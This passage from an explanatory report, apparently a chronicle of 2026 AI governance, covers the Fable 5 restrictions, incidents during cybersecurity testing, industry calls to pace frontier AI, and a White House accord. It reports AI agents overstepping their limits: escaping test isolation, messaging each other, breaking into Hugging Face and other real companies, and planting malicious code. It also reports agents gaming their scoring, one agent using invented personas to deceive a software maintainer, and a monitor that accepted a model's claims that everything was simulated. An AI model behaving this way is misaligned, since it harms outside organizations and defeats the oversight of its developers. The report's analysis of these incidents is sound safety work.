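*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The article gives no figure for June, but it allows a rough estimate of the loss. More than two months after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for about 11 per cent of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. If it would have earned the same share of revenue during the 19 days, at May's rate, Anthropic lost about $270 million, or less if customers paid for Opus 4.8 instead. That is only 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, but more than a third of the average monthly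 increase in monthly revenue between May and July, which is consistent with the slowdown Hammond reported.

The loss was small partly because Fable 5 was expensive and many businesses did not need it. Hammond's sources said uptake was slow after July 1 mainly because of price and performance, and secondarily because of political uncertainty. Growth slowed again in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to customers' dislike of some Opus models, the rules on keeping customer data, and strong competition from OpenAI.

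A longer pause could cost far more than these figures suggest. Customers who expect a model back within weeks have little reason to sign with a competitor, and a rival cannot train a new frontier model in response in 19 days. Ramp's American data also cannot show whether foreign customers left, though they had the most reason to because the order was aimed at them. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

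Investors had to consider that the government might act against Anthropic again. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic's most likely valuation after a stock market listing was about $1.1 trillion, barely changed by the order. Its estimate for a bad outcome fell to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. Anthropic later warned in its share prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This risk matters more to a company about to sell shares, and Semafor reported during the standoff that the planned listing was adding to the pressure on Anthropic.

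### Approved organizations came back first

Lutnick's letter of June 26 listed the organizations that could use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees could use it too, although two weeks earlier the government had excluded people by nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before the heavily filtered Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than filters, which Amazon had bypassed. Restricted access let both sides end part of the shutdown while they negotiated over the rest. It also returned the model to some of the defenders who had lost it.

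Anthropic's Project Glasswing was international, but the government's June 26 list contained only US institutions. Semafor reported that officials had worried about the links to China of one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The US government had taken over from Anthropic in choosing members, and organizations in allied countries had even less say than before.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to an approved list before releasing it to the public. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the list a short-term step and the best route to wider availability. A government can use such a list to shorten a pause, as with Mythos 5, or to delay a launch, as with GPT-5.6, which would otherwise have gone to general release at once.

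### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and within days of Fable 5's return some users complained that the model had become more restrictive. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own filters stop these requests, the classifier does little to keep an attacker from finding such flaws. It would mainly help against people who try to use the same technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

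Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- Officials get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It supplies staff and computing power for joint security research.
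- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of a bypass. The scale would consider how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known what to test, though they could still have disagreed about what the technique might do on harder targets.

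These promises fit an executive order of June 2, which lets developers voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before release. At a hearing in July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. The threat gives a company a reason to accept a delay even when it does not trust its rivals to do so, provided the rivals face the same threat. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to all.

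## July to October 2026: Models cause incidents during testing

The June order against Fable 5 was about what customers might do with a model on general sale. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models had attacked real organizations or people during tests, with no customer involved. Some of the models were already on sale, but the testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack.

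### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym on its own computers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, but without its usual filters.

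OpenAI meant each agent (a copy of a model working on its own) to do its task alone and without internet access. However, the agents could fetch software from a shared internal store, and they found ways to leave each other messages there and to reach the internet through it. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so the agents that tried to get around these limits were mostly stuck on very hard or impossible tasks.

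METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out the secret codes their tasks required, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On all three accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had told them to attack a company.

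METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says that any cuts important to its conclusions are noted in the text.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, stole credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account at another service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

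Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Three days later OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network, and on July 20 it connected the two. It could have acted much earlier. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, two weeks before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, a security tool flagged the activity, but staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this decision. The agents then overloaded the software store, which went down on July 4. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

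### One testing company, four AI developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that all three incidents happened in tests before release. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

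Opus 4.7, which Anthropic put on general sale in April, caused the most serious harm. In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5, which vetted users received in June, uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen systems ran the code during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The third, a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, broke into another company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

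The review had missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' judgment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that they had believed this too readily. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

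Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test with Irregular. The news site The Information reported the story first. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and reported that it had changed the company's internal systems. Meta had released the model in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). According to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, Irregular said the cause was the same error that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI disclosed a similar case with Irregular in the same week.

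Google took longer to acknowledge that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. Google knew by July but confirmed the intrusions only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. It said that disclosure had not been necessary, because the model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Willison, who summarized the Journal's report, does not say which version of Gemini it was or whether it had been released.

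### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with their filters against misuse switched off. It deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it too. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, especially as most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

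That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On July 28, an alert about unusual data leaving the institute's systems exposed the activity, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

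iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic still offered the model only by invitation. The most serious conduct in the exercise therefore came from a model whose access was already restricted.

### Which measures could have prevented the incidents

The table compares the four main ways of holding back a model. It groups the Irregular tests together because their circumstances were so similar.

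| Incident | Gated access | Capability removal | Release delay | Training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, OpenAI ran the test itself | Only if done before the test | No | Probably, if OpenAI had used it to fix the problems seen in May |
| Irregular's tests for four developers | No, Irregular was an approved tester | Only if it covered basic hacking | Only if used to review earlier tests | Only postpones the test |
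| UK institute | No, Mythos 5 was already gated | Only if done before the test | No | Only postpones the test |

Gated access could not have prevented any of these incidents, because the testers would have had the models anyway, often with fewer safeguards than paying customers get. The UK institute therefore warned that agents in internal or privileged use can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models.

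Removing the models' hacking abilities could in principle have prevented these incidents, but a developer would normally run the tests before deciding what to remove. Partial removal might also have achieved little. Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm described in Anthropic's July report, even though the company had experimented with weakening its hacking abilities. Anthropic's models also broke into systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords, so there was little specialized skill to remove.

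Leaving the safeguards on would have been more effective. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. In OpenAI's experiments, restoring the instructions and software that customers get could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. These are the companies' own results, and they already knew what to look for. Some safeguards would still have failed, including a monitor that Anthropic built to read its models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Testers also have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since otherwise they cannot learn what a model could do for someone who got around them.

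Delaying a release extends the period before release, when most of these incidents happened. A delay helps only if the company uses the time to find out what its models have already done during tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April and Mythos 5 in June without knowing about the January intrusion, although it had the transcripts. If Anthropic had read them promptly, Irregular might have closed the connection before the intrusions that began in April.

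The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for a training delay, and Amodei cited it in September when he called for slower development. OpenAI had trained the research model with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had become much more common over the course of one of the training runs that produced the model. If OpenAI had stopped training in late May, closed the route and corrected what it was rewarding, the model it tested in July would probably have been less inclined to behave this way. After the incident, OpenAI stopped all work on that model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release.

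Anthropic has experimental evidence that faulty training tasks contribute to such behavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. In April the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but also that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that happened. Such repairs take time, which is the practical argument for delaying training, though a delay would achieve nothing if a company then trained on the same faulty tasks.

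For the Irregular incidents, checking the internet connection would have been far easier than delaying a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four cases were a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. That explains how the models reached real companies, but not why some carried on after seeing that the companies were real. Better isolation is a less complete answer to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had tried to seal that environment and its agents got out through previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, developers will have to keep improving the isolation just to stay safe.

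More cases came to light in September and October, and Willison kept a list. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents working on web research tasks had traded thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks. They also found that other OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Restricting sales would not have prevented these incidents, because the developers were running the agents themselves.

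### What limits on release still prevent

Accidents in testing are only part of the danger, and limits on release still help against deliberate misuse. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like its own and make them more effective. Its agents were badly organized. They spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, they interfered with each other's work, and some refused to join the attack. A criminal group could choose a target and direct its agents toward it. Restricted access makes it harder for such a group to get the strongest model while defenders still have a head start.

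Limiting a model's release also reduces the number of copies running, and so the number of chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 intrusions. The rate among ordinary customers should be much lower, because few of them ask a model to hack anything and the safeguards are on. But if safeguards made intrusions 100 times rarer, running 100 times as many copies would produce the same number of incidents. A general release could easily add that many copies, so keeping a model off the market can prevent accidents even if each customer's copy is much safer than one under test.

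But a company can run many copies without selling any. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A limit on the number of copies would have to cover testing and other internal use as well as sales, and outsiders would need a way to check compliance. Google's two months of silence suggest that outsiders cannot count on companies to report every incident.

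## June to September 2026: Companies call for a joint slowdown

Almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic called for a way to slow frontier AI worldwide, and OpenAI made a similar call four days later. Both companies were worried about recursive self-improvement, but neither asked anyone to slow down at that point. In September, after the summer's incidents, Amodei asked for a slowdown, and the leaders of three rival companies agreed the same day.

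### June: Anthropic asks for the means to stop

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could keep up. Quartz (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive told CNN he had no "brake pedal" and might want one some day.

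Favaro and Clark based their case largely on Anthropic's internal figures. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

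Claude was worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to make a poor choice. A separate copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview had a better idea in 64 per cent of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These figures are good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but much weaker evidence that it could soon direct research by itself.

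Favaro and Clark wrote that a real pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and check on each other. The developers would have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Favaro and Clark never mention China, without which a global pause is unachievable.

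Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and there was a way to verify it. Like the conditional promise in its February policy, this offer might help persuade other developers to slow down. But nobody had built a way to verify a slowdown, so Anthropic could continue without slowing down and still keep its promise.

### Why not pause alone?

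Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would change who leads and would not start the wider public deliberation they thought was missing.

According to Anthropic's figures, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued and one of two evenly matched companies paused, its rival's models would be able to complete tasks twice as long as its own could after four months, and eight times as long after a year. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, agrees that one company's pause would accomplish little.

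The claim about deliberation is harder to accept, because no leading company had tried a pause. In September one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the race between the companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits his resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. A pause by a leading company would probably have attracted at least as much attention, although that might not have led to a joint limit.

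Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the leading company could act alone by not using its best model for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. Howard reasoned that the frontier would then stand still by definition. That would last only until a rival used the model to build a better one. The rival would then have to accept the same rule, so the plan also depends on agreement. The plan does highlight a gap between what Anthropic said and what it did. Five days after the June paper, the company released Fable 5 with a limit on other developers' frontier research but none on its own. Howard himself did not want a slowdown and would have preferred to open AI self-improvement to as many people as possible.

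### OpenAI proposes an international body

On June 3, the day before Anthropic's paper came out, OpenAI argued in a report that no single company should decide how fast AI develops and that democratic governments must set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the report in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

On June 8 OpenAI went further when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling for an international organization that would coordinate the leading developers and could slow frontier development when needed. The post also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found this combination awkward. It also noted that OpenAI had softened the goal. In October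 2025 the company had aimed for a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, but now it expected AI to do a significant part of its research alongside people by then.

The organization OpenAI proposed did not exist, so the proposal did not yet limit what OpenAI could do. A company could still sincerely want both an automated researcher and a body with the power to stop it.

### July: A standards body and a statement by employees

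In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would write tests for AI risks and run them on new models before broad release. The US government would help launch it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). His plan was more concrete than either of the June calls, but it applied at a later stage, shortly before a model's broad release. Such a body might have delayed the launch of Fable 5, though it would not have had to test the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

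On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

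The signatories warned that automated research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing it, but did not say what the tools should be or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, thought that so much agreement among bitter rivals was a warning sign.

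### September: Amodei asks for slower development now

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) presents his essay alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's response to calls for a slowdown. Bessent said on September 8 that America could not pause because China would not.

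Amodei published his essay on September 12. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

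His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. They examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government help because of antitrust law.
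- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as they can verify compliance.

CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* gives more detail on the first two steps. Evaluators would have a desk, an access card and the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and could publish their findings without the company editing them. The limits on progress would take the form of checkpoints. For example, a model that could escape from ordinary containment would need certification before its developer went further. A developer with good safeguards might pass quickly, so the rule would slow careless developers more.

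For the third step, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modeled on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

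### What the extra time is for

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers would have had little to study. He wrote that looking for deception or cheating in the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and break out of tests, so researchers can look for the cause in the training and test a fix, as Anthropic did with its training tasks in April.

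This argument is convincing for alignment research but less so for the other benefits a pause could have provided. Companies and governments could have used 2023 to work out how to verify a slowdown, because that work does not require a dangerous model. Three years later, the employees asked for verification tools in their statement.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. That much time seems hard to get, because he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead. By his own estimate of that lead, an agreement among democratic countries could add a year at most, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

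According to The New Indian Express, he wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to widen the lead, while also seeking Beijing's cooperation. The newspaper argues that he has the balance wrong, citing a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the case that best fits his essay, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Yet the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with China. Chip controls could still give a leader more time to pause safely, even if they didn't change the follower's mind. But they also strain relations with China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve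 an American monopoly.

### The rivals' replies

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies in order. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had backed the 2023 letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

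Altman gave more details a few days later, in a statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Like Amodei, he said pacing did not mean stopping. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also said companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. In June OpenAI had stressed that governments must decide, but Altman now wanted companies to do what they could first and turn to governments mainly for international agreements. On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

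The calls differ in what they would restrain and in how far they commit the people making them.

| Call | What it would restrain | Slow down now? | What the caller promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 4 | Training and self-improvement | No, build the means first | It expects to slow if rivals verifiably do |
| OpenAI, June 8 | Frontier development in general | No, create a body that could order it | None reported |
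| Hassabis, July | Release | No, test models before release | None reported |
| Employees, July 28 | Automated AI research | No, develop the tools first | None |
| Amodei, September 12 | Training and self-improvement | Yes | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman, September | Training | Yes | Evaluators, and safety cases before major training runs |
| Musk and Hassabis, September 12 | As in Amodei's essay | Yes, in principle | None reported |

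Even in September, the firmest promises were about inspection. Evaluators can report whether a company is keeping to a limit on the pace of development, but only once someone has set that limit. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher speaking on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say how fast it is moving. He still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

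Inspection is still useful because, in an assurance game, each company has to be confident that its rival will slow down. Evaluators who can publish what they see inside the rival are one of the few sources of that confidence.

President Trump was not persuaded. He said during a trip to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. He also called fears about AI a hoax.

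### A pledge before a share listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, three days before it published the paper on self-improvement. Dawn (2026) noted that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, also drew attention to the timing.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. He called the paper "cost-free" rhetoric in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The analyst Rob Enderle said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) that the company was advertising its abilities to investors. Another analyst, Holger Mueller, wondered whether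 it wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead in sales to businesses.

Marcus was right that the June offer required no sacrifice from Anthropic at the time. The timing is weaker evidence of a motive, because telling investors that a product may soon need an international pause is an odd way to sell shares, unless the company expects them to believe the implied claim about the product's power and ignore the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI would both soon answer to shareholders, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* instead interprets their calls as a plea for somebody else to take control before they lost the freedom to slow down.

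The charge fit OpenAI less well by September. Altman announced that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI may have had several reasons to postpone its listing, but the delay is hard to describe as preparation for one. Anthropic did not postpone its listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's worry is probably genuine but concludes that it comes second to his commercial ambitions.

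New York Assemblymember Alex Bores suggested that what the companies fund in Washington may reveal more than their essays do. He pointed to technology firms' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of judging corporate claims, he thought Anthropic's Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

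Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they waited for the government, everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and leave the established ones in charge. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit.

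Fixed costs are the strongest part of this case. A hypothetical $20 million audit would cost about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. However, Amodei asked for rules on frontier companies, and a start-up of that size is unlikely to be one. Until it reached the frontier, it could narrow the leaders' lead while they slowed down. A limit on every developer, by contrast, can preserve that lead.

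Karpf instead accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. This is only partly fair, since the essay calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, who can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff working beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry's own funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would not be independent. He thinks they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

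Amodei cannot satisfy both Sacks and Karpf with the same act. Sacks would take voluntary restraint as a sign of good faith, while Karpf thinks voluntary oversight is worth little unless it is backed by law. Anthropic gives each of them part of what he wants by admitting evaluators first and asking for a law afterward.

### People who wanted more

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would solve the problem of careless American rivals by binding companies that refused to cooperate, but it would not bind China. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, Chinese developers could catch up within six to twelve months if American companies stopped completely, though they might need longer to the extent that they depend on copying American models.

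Coxon left Anthropic on September 8 because he did not want to contribute to the race. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but admitted it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

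Coxon and Hubinger faced the company's dilemma as individuals. A researcher who stays helps the company compete, but one who leaves gives up any influence over how it builds its models and can usually be replaced. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted by Albergotti, had argued in 2025 that Anthropic does harm simply by building frontier AI, because a safety-minded company doing so makes it seem acceptable for anyone. In the same debate, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, defended Anthropic as well placed to work on the problem, but thought it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence.

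Amodei's optimism also drew criticism from people who wanted him to go further. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei keeps asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The disagreement affects what a slowdown would be for. Companies mainly need time if careful work is enough to make AI safe, but if it isn't, they would also need to be ready to stop when the extra time ran out.

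## September to December 2026: The White House accord and the obstacles to a joint limit

On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to check their models more thoroughly and to let outsiders examine those checks, but did not promise to slow down.

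### What the companies signed

The two-page text describes four layers of control for every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
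- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord leaves open whether lawmakers should later make the four layers mandatory.

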